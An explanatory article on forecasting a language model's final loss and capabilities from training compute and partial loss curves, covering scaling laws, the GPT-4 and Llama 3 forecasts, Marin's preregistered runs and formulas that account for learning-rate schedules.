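# Forecasting a finished AI model's capabilities from its loss and compute during training

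## What a training run reports and what has to be forecast from it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developer trains it by running an enormous amount of text through the network in batches and, after each batch, adjusting the network's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make its predictions slightly better. Throughout training, the developer can track the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, and the amount of computation spent so far. Neither number directly measures what the finished model will be able to do, such as write working software or help somebody make a pathogen, so anyone who wants to know that in advance has to forecast it.

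Developers first made such forecasts because a large training run costs so much that they usually get only one attempt. In late 2026 the forecasts also became a matter of policy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that developers use loss to inform shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with his company's own loss curve and a list of drawbacks. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each developer would adopt a series of limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross the next one until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. The usefulness of a limit based on loss depends on how well loss tracks capability.

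### Loss and perplexity

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over every token to be predicted. A lower loss means better predictions, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

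Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.9 and "chocolate" 0.145. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.11 and 1.93, and the loss is their average, 0.91. Most of the loss comes from "chocolate" because the model gave it the lowest probability.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.91 is a perplexity of about 2.48, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between about two and a half equally likely tokens. Dividing 1 by the perplexity gives the typical probability of the true token, about 0.40. This is a geometric mean; the ordinary average of the three probabilities above is higher, about 0.52. A loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.14 and a typical probability of about 0.47. The gain from 0.40 to 0.47 multiplies with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the model with the lower loss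 gives the true text more than three million times as much probability.

A loss figure means little unless the reader knows which text it was measured on. Developers use held-out text, meaning text kept out of training, because a model can score well on a passage just by having seen it before. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used OpenAI's internal code. The losses OpenAI published in 2026 also come from its own code, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes them as the losses of 13 models on a fixed held-out dataset.

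Losses are also hard to compare when developers split text into tokens differently. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* cautions that this choice directly affects perplexity. For example, if two models give a whole document the same probability, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800 longer ones, their losses per token will differ. If the first model's loss is 0.91, the second's is 1.14, because the same total is spread over fewer tokens. Their perplexities are 2.48 and 3.12, although they predict the document equally well. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens, but only if they know how each developer split the text.

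### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation, which Kaplan and colleagues used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) while working at OpenAI, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it.

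DeepMind's Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Six times 70 billion times 1.4 trillion is about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, gives the budget as 5.76 × 10²³, so the approximation is about 2 per cent too high. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had the same budget, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For Gopher the approximation gives 5.0 × 10²³, which is an eighth too low. These errors are small enough for most purposes, since the budgets of different models differ by factors of ten or a thousand.

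The European Union's AI Act already uses training compute to help determine which models count as general-purpose. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video, unless it is a specialised model that lacks general abilities. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one of the European Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold.

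Compute measures how much computation went into training a model, but developers keep getting more capability from the same amount, which researchers call improving compute efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that reaching a given capability takes about one-sixth as much training compute each year as it did the year before. Loss reflects any part of this improvement that makes the model better at prediction, which is one argument for reporting loss alongside compute.

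### Checkpoints, schedules and post-training

During a run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a working model, so the developer can measure its loss and also give it exams or programming problems.

A checkpoint from the middle of a run is worse than the amount of training it has had would suggest, because of the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and the schedule sets how that rate changes over the run, usually shrinking it towards the end. Large updates make fast progress but keep overshooting, and when they shrink, the model settles and its loss drops further. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model stopped long before the end of a schedule planned for 130 billion tokens has a higher loss than a model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, whose schedule was planned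 to end at that point.

Schedules can also mislead a developer who compares two runs halfway through. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with two different optimisers (the procedures that turn errors into parameter updates), and the optimiser that produced the clearly better final model took the lead only about 80 per cent of the way through training.

All of this belongs to pretraining, the phase in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining produces the base model, and the pretraining loss describes only that model. Post-training is everything afterwards, including fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

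### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or test scores to model size, data or compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the final pretraining loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other five quantities are constants that the researchers estimated from the runs. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text.

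As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero at rates set by the exponents α and β, while E stays constant. If α were 0.3, for instance, ten times as many parameters would halve the size term, and halving it again would take another tenfold increase. The loss therefore keeps falling, but each further reduction of the same size takes a larger increase in parameters or data.

The formula also gives the model size and amount of data that produce the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Compute C is roughly 6ND, so with C fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The best model size grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of data in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). The fitted exponents were 0.46 and 0.54, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about three times the parameters and three and a half times the tokens.

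The law closely fits the runs used to derive it, but forecasting requires it to hold for larger runs too. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this on the original data by fitting the formula to runs that used less compute and predicting those that used more. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

### From the numbers to a forecast

Judging a model's danger from a half-finished training run takes four steps. Forecasters predict the final loss from the unfinished run, downstream scores (results on tasks and benchmarks) from the final loss, the post-trained system's abilities from the base model's, and hazardous capabilities (those that could cause severe harm) from general ability.

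A developer can forecast the final loss in two ways. The first is to train a series of small models to the end, fit a scaling law to them and extrapolate to the large one. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss this way, without using any partial results from GPT-4. This method works before the large run has properly begun, but it assumes the large run will behave like the small ones. The second is to extend the loss curve from the early part of the large run. That forecast reflects anything peculiar to the run, but the forecaster has to allow for the drop in loss that comes when the learning rate shrinks.

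In their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule length for all their models. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that they therefore took mid-run losses as a guide to what shorter runs could achieve. This made training on less data look worse than it was, and contributed to the advice that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Much of the field then built models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on.

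Gopher and Chinchilla show why predicting downstream scores from loss is a separate problem. They had the same compute budget, but Chinchilla reached a lower loss and scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0. Lower loss went with greater ability, and compute alone would not have predicted the difference. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and its unprompted text was about as toxic as Gopher's, so loss alone doesn't show which skills a model has. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected when OpenAI published its losses that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

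Researchers often compare models across many tests using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Anthropic keeps an internal version whose scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

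Post-training once seemed to add little to a base model's capabilities. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Post-training has since become much more extensive. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps to make MAI-Thinking-1, and trained separate specialist models for scientific reasoning and coding along the way. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) compared 19 reasoning models with public parameters and found that, among models with equally good base models, later ones scored higher, by about 6.9 ECI points per year of release date. Pretraining loss cannot reflect any of this gain.

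Hazardous capability is even harder to infer from loss and compute, and developers judge it by testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model behind both could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic had the model available to test and still held that view "with some uncertainty". Fable and Mythos have the same loss and compute because they are one model with two levels of safeguards, but Fable refuses some biology and cybersecurity tasks that Mythos will do for vetted users.

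A developer rarely has to rely on forecasting alone. It can test a current checkpoint, try some post-training on it, and forecast only what the rest of the run will add. A regulator that receives only the reported loss and compute has no model to test, so it must take all four steps using those numbers alone. An error in its forecast of the final loss then carries through to its judgement about weapons.

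## Developers' published forecasts of their own models

A developer is best placed to forecast its own model because it chooses the data, architecture and learning-rate schedule and can train as many small trial versions as its budget allows. OpenAI and Meta published forecasts of their flagship models alongside the results, for GPT-4 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024. The most informative examples since then come from Marin, a much smaller project that announces its forecasts before training ends.

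### GPT-4

OpenAI put much of the GPT-4 project's effort into training methods that behave predictably as models grow. It fitted the final losses of its small models with

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute and a, b and c are constants. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c plays the same part as E in the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues. Because OpenAI's formula contains only compute, it can work only if the large run follows the same rule as the small ones for dividing compute between model size and data.

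Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on the company's internal code by fitting a curve to the losses of small models that used about 10,000 times less compute. GPT-4's final loss fell on that curve. OpenAI describes the accuracy as high but gives no error figure, and its chart sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can't see the real amount.

A loss on code is hard to interpret, so OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python program. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI fitted

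−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α × C^(−k)

The left-hand side is the negative logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged over the set of problems P. The constants α and k are positive, so as compute grows this average falls towards zero and the pass rates rise towards 100 per cent. If k were 0.1, a thousand times as much compute would halve the average. A small model with a typical pass rate of 10 per cent has an average of 2.30. Halving that gives 1.15, which is a typical pass rate of about 32 per cent.

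The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, so the rate must be above zero, and very low rates are hard to measure. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. It excluded the 15 hardest problems in HumanEval and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. It fitted the formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest bucket, the only one OpenAI charted, and almost as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI doesn't explain this result, which is surprising because small models solve easy problems often enough to give good estimates of their pass rates.

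For safety, the forecast's omission of hard problems is a bigger limitation than its error on one bucket. A developer would most want warning of abilities that small models lack entirely, but this method only works on problems that small models solve at least occasionally. The forecast also predicted an average of logarithms over selected problems rather than the headline HumanEval score, which was 67.0 per cent for GPT-4 and 48.1 per cent for GPT-3.5.

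OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition that collected tasks on which larger models do worse. The task asks whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad bet won. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, so extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

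Outside researchers have had less success than OpenAI at forecasting pass rates across large gaps in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests forecasts of one benchmark pass rate for Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters and a training compute of about 2.16 × 10²² FLOP, using checkpoints that took less compute. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of Pythia-12B's compute. Beyond that, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered a factor of 1,000. The two results are compatible, since OpenAI had designed its small runs for forecasting and excluded the hardest problems, but GPT-4 looks like a favourable case.

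### Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's two-step method for forecasting its flagship model's benchmark accuracy from compute. The paper illustrates the method with ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school multiple-choice science questions.

In the first step, Meta measured the negative log-likelihood that each small model gave to the correct test answers, which is the same kind of quantity as pretraining loss but computed only on those answers. Meta fitted a linear relation between this quantity and training compute, and extended the line to the flagship's budget. In the second step, Meta converted likelihood into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The small models had between 40 million and 16 billion parameters and used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. The flagship had 405 billion parameters and used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the largest of these budgets.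 It scored slightly above the forecast.

Meta describes this as an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude, a figure that is rounded up slightly and applies fully only to the first step. For the second step, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used much more compute than the small runs and so helped determine the upper part of the curve. Those models were trained on a different data mix and split text into tokens differently, so Meta assumed that one curve fits both families. A developer without an earlier generation of large models would have had to guess at that part of the curve.

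ARC Challenge scores were also easy to forecast. GPT-4 had scored 96.3 per cent the year before and GPT-3.5 had scored 85.2 per cent, so a strong new model was likely to score within a narrow range. Academic researchers have since tried two-step forecasts on a wider range of tests, with mixed results.

The same paper reports a case in which a small model's result did not carry over to the large one. Meta tried annealing, or finishing a run on selected high-quality data while the learning rate shrinks towards zero. When that data included the training questions from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, the model with 8 billion parameters improved by 24.0 per cent on held-out GSM8K questions and 6.4 per cent on held-out MATH questions. The gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible, so a forecast based on the smaller model's gain would have been too high. According to Meta,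 the larger model could already reason well enough without this data.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's next big increase in scale was GPT-4.5, in February 2025. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told Big Technology that the model was proof that scaling could continue and was "at that next order of magnitude". OpenAI does not appear to have published a forecast to compare with that claim, though it was still tracking the same kind of loss internally. *GPT 4.5*, notes on an OpenAI podcast about the model, quotes the team calling the internal codebase its best held-out text and joking that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

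Users were less impressed. tmychow recalls in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that the launch video showed only small improvements over GPT-4o, and that GPT-4.5 did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model about 50 times cheaper. Chen's remark suggests that the scaling had gone roughly to plan. If so, a forecast of the loss would have been right but would have given little idea of how the model compared with its rivals.

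Marin's forecasts are much easier to check because Marin, an open project at the non-profit Open Athena, publishes its code, data recipes and training logs. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a family of models that the team trained to test scaling laws. The team used the smaller models to forecast the final loss of the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOP to train. They registered the forecast in advance, and it was within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss. Making the forecast took 300 times less compute than training the largest model.

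Marin then moved to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For one with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time, the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before launch. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the finished model's loss was lower than predicted. Hall (2026), the project's co-founder, puts the gap at under 1 per cent in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that a third model, Snowball, also finished within 1 per cent of its target.

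Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a 1 per cent error in forecasting it can correspond to a substantial difference in compute. The coding start-up Magic published its own scaling curves in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). When it raised its training compute from about 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, its loss fell by 4 per cent on private code, 6 per cent on research papers and 9 per cent on mathematical reasoning. At those rates, a 1 per cent difference in loss corresponds to between 1.3 and 1.8 times as much compute, and a 0.2 per cent difference to at most about 1.1 times. Magic also extended its curves beyond its largest run, in effect publishing a forecast that it has yet to test.

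Marin's biggest run so far trains a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. The team used runs 300 times smaller to forecast the model's final loss on Paloma, a collection of evaluation texts, and published the forecast early in the run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the forecast a lower bound on performance, because the team intended to keep improving the model as it trained. The forecast is therefore a weaker test than the Delphi forecast, since a result better than predicted would not count as a miss.

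In September Hall wrote that the run was in line with the predictions, and it finished on 5 November. Dial records that during the run the team updated the data mix, later moved to a second phase of it, and twice lengthened the passages that the model processes at once. These changes make the forecast's accuracy harder to judge. Dial points out that Snowball's training data contained more code, which is easier to predict than most text, so its loss is not directly comparable with that of the 129-billion-parameter model. A drop in training loss after the data changes may therefore mean only that the new text is easier to predict.

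Developers have published few forecasts that clearly failed. Marin's account of an earlier 32-billion-parameter model comes closest. Hall admits that the team more or less guessed the training settings. Marin reports that training behaved as expected for about 70,000 steps, although the loss spiked more often than in a smaller run. The team eventually had to change the architecture partway through training to finish the model. The model turned out well, but a scaling law could not have predicted that this change would save the run.

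### Reasons for caution

Developers usually decide whether to publish a forecast after seeing the result, and they have little reason to publicise a failed one. Published successes are therefore almost no evidence of how often such forecasts succeed. OpenAI charted one of six HumanEval buckets, and Meta showed one benchmark. For comparison, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of the cases they collected.

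Publicly registering a forecast before the result exists deals with much of this problem. OpenAI recorded its HumanEval forecasts before training ended but published them only with the outcome, so outsiders have to take its word for the timing. In the same report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large runs and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Frontier developers do not appear to have adopted the practice publicly.

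Registration also limits what a forecaster can adjust afterwards. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling laws, that the choice of equation, training setup and optimisation method can each change the fitted law and the conclusions drawn from it. A developer who tries five equations and publishes the one that matched the result has much weaker evidence than a developer who committed to one equation at the start.

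Developers can also make a model easier to forecast by building it conservatively. Dial explains that Marin wanted an architecture it was confident would scale predictably, and that a design very different from its previous two would have lacked their evidence of stability. Careful tuning also helps. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models. But in the paper's own experiments, scaling laws held even for models with a few million parameters when tuning was rigorous, though the researchers still advise care in extrapolating them. A good forecast therefore partly reflects the skill and caution of the team that made the model, so a regulator can't assume that every developer's forecasts will be as good, or even that the same developer's will be after it switches to a new design.

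Outsiders mostly can't reproduce these forecasts either. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Meta disclosed far more, but its published numbers aren't fully consistent. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the best number of training tokens for a compute budget C as 0.29 × C^0.53, and reports that this comes to 16.55 trillion for the flagship model's budget. The printed constants give about 10.5 trillion, and rounding can explain only part of the difference.

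Kaplan, at Anthropic, says that loss predicts how strong a model will be after pretraining, so frontier developers presumably still make these forecasts in private. Outsiders can check only the forecasts from Marin, whose largest run used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of the compute Meta used for its flagship Llama 3 model two years earlier.

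## Experiments on predicting final loss from part of a run

OpenAI and Marin made their forecasts from small models trained to the end. The alternative is to predict the large run's final loss from the first part of its own loss curve, which would suit an outsider who receives little besides the curve. Since 2024, several research groups have tested formulas for this. The formulas' errors are often well below 1 per cent, but only when the forecaster knows the learning-rate schedule and the developer changes nothing else.

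### Why nobody can extend the curve by eye

Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls near the end. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) shows that under this schedule the loss declines slowly while the rate is constant and much faster once the rate starts to fall. Under the older cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually from early on, the loss curve flattens at the end. Two runs on different schedules can therefore have the same loss halfway through but quite different final losses.

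The loss drops suddenly when large updates stop overshooting. The same paper explains this with an analogy from earlier research, in which the model travels down a river valley and its height represents the loss. While the learning rate is high, the model bounces up the sides of the valley. The loss fully reflects its progress downstream only once the rate falls and the model settles towards the river.

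Marin used such a schedule for its Delphi models, lowering the learning rate linearly to zero over the last 20 per cent of training. The first three-quarters of the 25-billion-parameter run therefore included none of this decay.

### A formula that includes the schedule

*Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives a formula for the loss at every step of a run. Annealing here means lowering the learning rate.

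They begin with a run at a constant rate. Each of its steps is also the last step of a shorter constant-rate run, so a scaling law for final losses, like that of Hoffmann and colleagues, should hold at every step. For a model of fixed size, this gives

L(s) = L0 + A × s^(−α)

where L(s) is the loss on held-out text after s steps, and L0, A and α are positive constants.

Their next change is to stop counting all steps equally. A step at a low learning rate moves the parameters less, so it should count for less. Tissue and colleagues replace the number of steps with the summed learning rate,

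S1 = η1 + η2 + … + ηs

where ηi is the learning rate at step i. S1 is roughly the total distance that the parameters have moved.

The formula still lacks the extra drop during annealing. The simplest guess is that this drop depends only on how far the rate has fallen. To test this, the researchers lowered the rate and then raised it again, and found that the loss kept falling for a while after the rate had turned. They therefore gave annealing a memory:

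m_i = λ × m_(i−1) + (η_(i−1) − η_i)

S2 = m_1 + m_2 + … + m_s

Each reduction in the rate adds to m, and its contribution then fades by a factor of λ per step. With λ at 0.999, the value used in all their experiments, a reduction takes effect over roughly 1,000 steps and eventually adds 1,000 times its own size to S2. If the rate rises, S2 falls. The complete formula is

L(s) = L0 + A × S1^(−α) − C × S2

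where C is another positive constant.

To test their formula, Tissue and colleagues trained a model with 594 million parameters (not counting embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers) for 20,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once on a cosine schedule. They fitted the formula's four constants to those two loss curves, then predicted the full curves of 60,000-step runs on schedules they had not used in the fit, including one in which the rate repeatedly rose and fell. The average error was about 0.2 per cent. They also report accurate predictions for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula closely fits the published loss curve of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, but that is much easier than predicting a curve before the run has finished.

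These tests were easier than a real forecast in one respect, because the researchers could estimate C from a cosine run that had already finished annealing. In a run that is still at a constant learning rate, S2 is zero, so its curve contains no information about C. The forecaster has to take C from other runs, usually of smaller models, but Tissue and colleagues found that the annealing drop grows with model size. They adjust for this by multiplying S2 by a power of the number of parameters. With this adjustment, they accurately predicted the curve of a 1.2-billion-parameter model from those of smaller ones.

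### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented constants, L0 is 2.5, A, α and C are all 0.5, and λ is 0.999. The run will last 50,000 steps. The learning rate is 0.0002 for the first 40,000 steps, then falls linearly to zero over the last 10,000. A forecaster has the loss curve up to step 25,000, where S1 is 25,000 × 0.0002 = 5, S2 is zero, and the loss is 2.5 + 0.5/√5, or 2.724.

A naive forecaster fits the loss curve so far and extends it to step 50,000. Even if the fit is perfect, this assumes that the learning rate never falls, so S1 reaches 10 and the predicted final loss is 2.5 + 0.5/√10, or 2.658.

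A forecaster who knows the schedule calculates both sums. The first 40,000 steps add 8 to S1. The last 10,000 have an average rate of 0.0001 and add 1, for a total of 9. The rate falls by 0.0002 altogether, which would eventually add 0.2 to S2, but the latest reductions have not yet had their full effect, and the exact sum is 0.18. The predicted final loss is

2.5 + 0.5/√9 − 0.5 × 0.18 = 2.577

The naive forecast is too high by 0.081, or about 3 per cent. Ignoring the schedule is as serious here as misjudging the amount of training by a factor of four, because at a constant learning rate the run would need about 213,000 steps to reach a loss of 2.577, compared with a planned length of less than a quarter of that.

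Someone who saw only the last 5,000 steps might make the opposite mistake and expect more training to bring further rapid gains. The loss falls by 0.052 over those steps, more than it fell between steps 25,000 and 40,000. But the learning rate has reached zero by the end, so further steps would not change the model.

### The Multi-Power Law

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, argue that a lower rate takes effect more gradually than the formula from Tissue and colleagues implies. In one experiment they trained a model for 8,000 steps, cut the rate abruptly by 70 per cent and measured how much lower the loss became than in a constant-rate run with the same summed learning rate. The gap grew to about 0.09. It kept creeping up for longer than an exponential curve would allow, and a power law fitted it better. Their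 formula is

L(t) = L0 + A × (S1 + SW)^(−α) − B × Σ (η_(k−1) − η_k) × [1 − (C × η_k^(−γ) × S_k + 1)^(−β)]

Here SW is the summed learning rate of the warmup, S_k is the summed rate from step k to the current step t, and Σ runs over all steps k up to t. The first part works as before. Each reduction in the rate has its own term, which starts near zero and gradually approaches B times the size of the reduction. The formula has seven constants to fit, and its C differs from the C in the earlier formula.

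Luo and colleagues trained models with 25, 100 and 400 million parameters. For each size, they fitted the formula to three runs: a constant-learning-rate run and a cosine run of 24,000 steps each, and a 16,000-step run with one abrupt cut in the learning rate. They then tested it on constant and cosine runs three times as long, warmup-stable-decay runs, and runs with cuts of other sizes, none of which were used for fitting. The average errors were 0.12, 0.13 and 0.19 per cent from the smallest model to the largest, and the worst errors were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 per cent. On the same runs, the formula from Tissue and colleagues had average errors of 0.14 to 0.25 per cent and worst errors of 0.47 to 1.00 per cent. Luo and colleagues also predicted 72,000-step runs of a 1-billion-parameter model from 24,000-step runs.

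On average, the newer formula is only slightly more accurate. The two formulas differ much more when researchers use them to search for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss. This search is a demanding test because it tends to find schedules whose loss the formula underestimates. The schedule that Luo and colleagues found with their own formula had an actual loss more than 0.02 lower than the cosine schedule's. They prove that the same search with the older formula leads to a poor schedule. A formula that works well on ordinary schedules may therefore fail on an unusual one.

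The Multi-Power Law was less accurate at higher peak learning rates, and its predictions drifted slightly from the actual curves on long runs. Its constants also depend on the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates.

Both formulas get far more information from a run than an ordinary scaling law, which uses only the final loss. To forecast a 400-million-parameter model's loss after 128,000 steps, Luo and colleagues fitted their formula to two complete 24,000-step loss curves. An ordinary law fitted to the final losses of six cosine runs, ranging from 14,960 to 72,000 steps, had more than three times the error and needed about five times the compute.

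Intermediate losses can improve forecasts even without a schedule term. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* describes a study in which Leshem Choshen and colleagues collected 485 models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws. They compared each law's prediction with the observed loss of a large model. Including intermediate checkpoints made the laws more accurate, except for checkpoints from roughly the first 10 billion tokens, which were too noisy. A mid-run loss is a biased estimate of the loss a finished run would reach, but the many extra data points can apparently outweigh the bias.

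### Loss curves that coincide

A small model's finished run can also serve as a template for a larger one. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers (the standard design for language models) with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict the next token of encoded images or chess games. They subtracted the estimated floor L0 from each model's loss, divided the result by its final value, and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves for all the model sizes fell on top of each other, which the researchers call collapse.

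For a constant learning rate, the reason is short. Suppose that the loss is

L0 + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

for t tokens and p parameters, in units that absorb the other constants. When a developer divides a compute budget in the best way between tokens and parameters, μ × t^(−μ) equals ν × p^(−ν) at the end of the run. The two terms then always have the same ratio, whatever the model's size. With r standing for ν/μ, the rescaled loss after a fraction x of training is

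(r × x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

The loss curves no longer depend on model size. They matched even more closely when the learning rate fell to zero. For up to half of the run, the curves of different-sized models differed less than those from repeated runs of one model with different random seeds.

Qiu and colleagues did not hold out any part of a run, since they needed each run's final loss to rescale its curve. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, turned the pattern into a forecasting method for language models. They divide each run's loss curve by its final loss, without subtracting a floor. As an invented example, suppose a small model's loss 30 per cent of the way through training was 1.10 times its final loss. If a large run with matching settings has a loss of 2.42 at the same point, its forecast final loss is 2.42/1.10, or 2.20.

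In experiments with models of about 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters, Bergsma and colleagues found that the curves coincide only if three settings match: the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter and the optimiser timescale. The timescale is the share of the run over which the optimiser effectively averages its updates. It equals the batch size divided by the product of the learning rate, the weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters) and the total number of tokens. Meta's Llama 2 models differ in their timescales and tokens per parameter, and their curves do not coincide.

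Bergsma and colleagues learned the shape of loss curves from models with 111 million parameters and used it to choose the best weight decay for larger models from partial runs. They needed 30 per cent of each run for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only 10 per cent for a 3.3-billion-parameter model. In both cases, the setting they picked gave almost the same final loss as the best one. Picking the run with the lowest loss at the 30 per cent mark failed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. However, ranking runs is easier than forecasting a loss, because an error that affects all the candidates equally leaves their order unchanged.

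### Forecasts from the settings alone

Xie, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization Hyper-parameter Laws for Large Language Models*, predict a run's final loss from its learning-rate schedule, model size and amount of data. Their method, Opt-Laws, doesn't use the run's loss curve, so a developer can apply it before training starts. They fitted 15 quantities derived from the schedule, model size and amount of data to the final losses of mixture-of-experts models with 8 × 1 million to 8 × 300 million parameters. They varied the peak learning rate and warmup length across runs.

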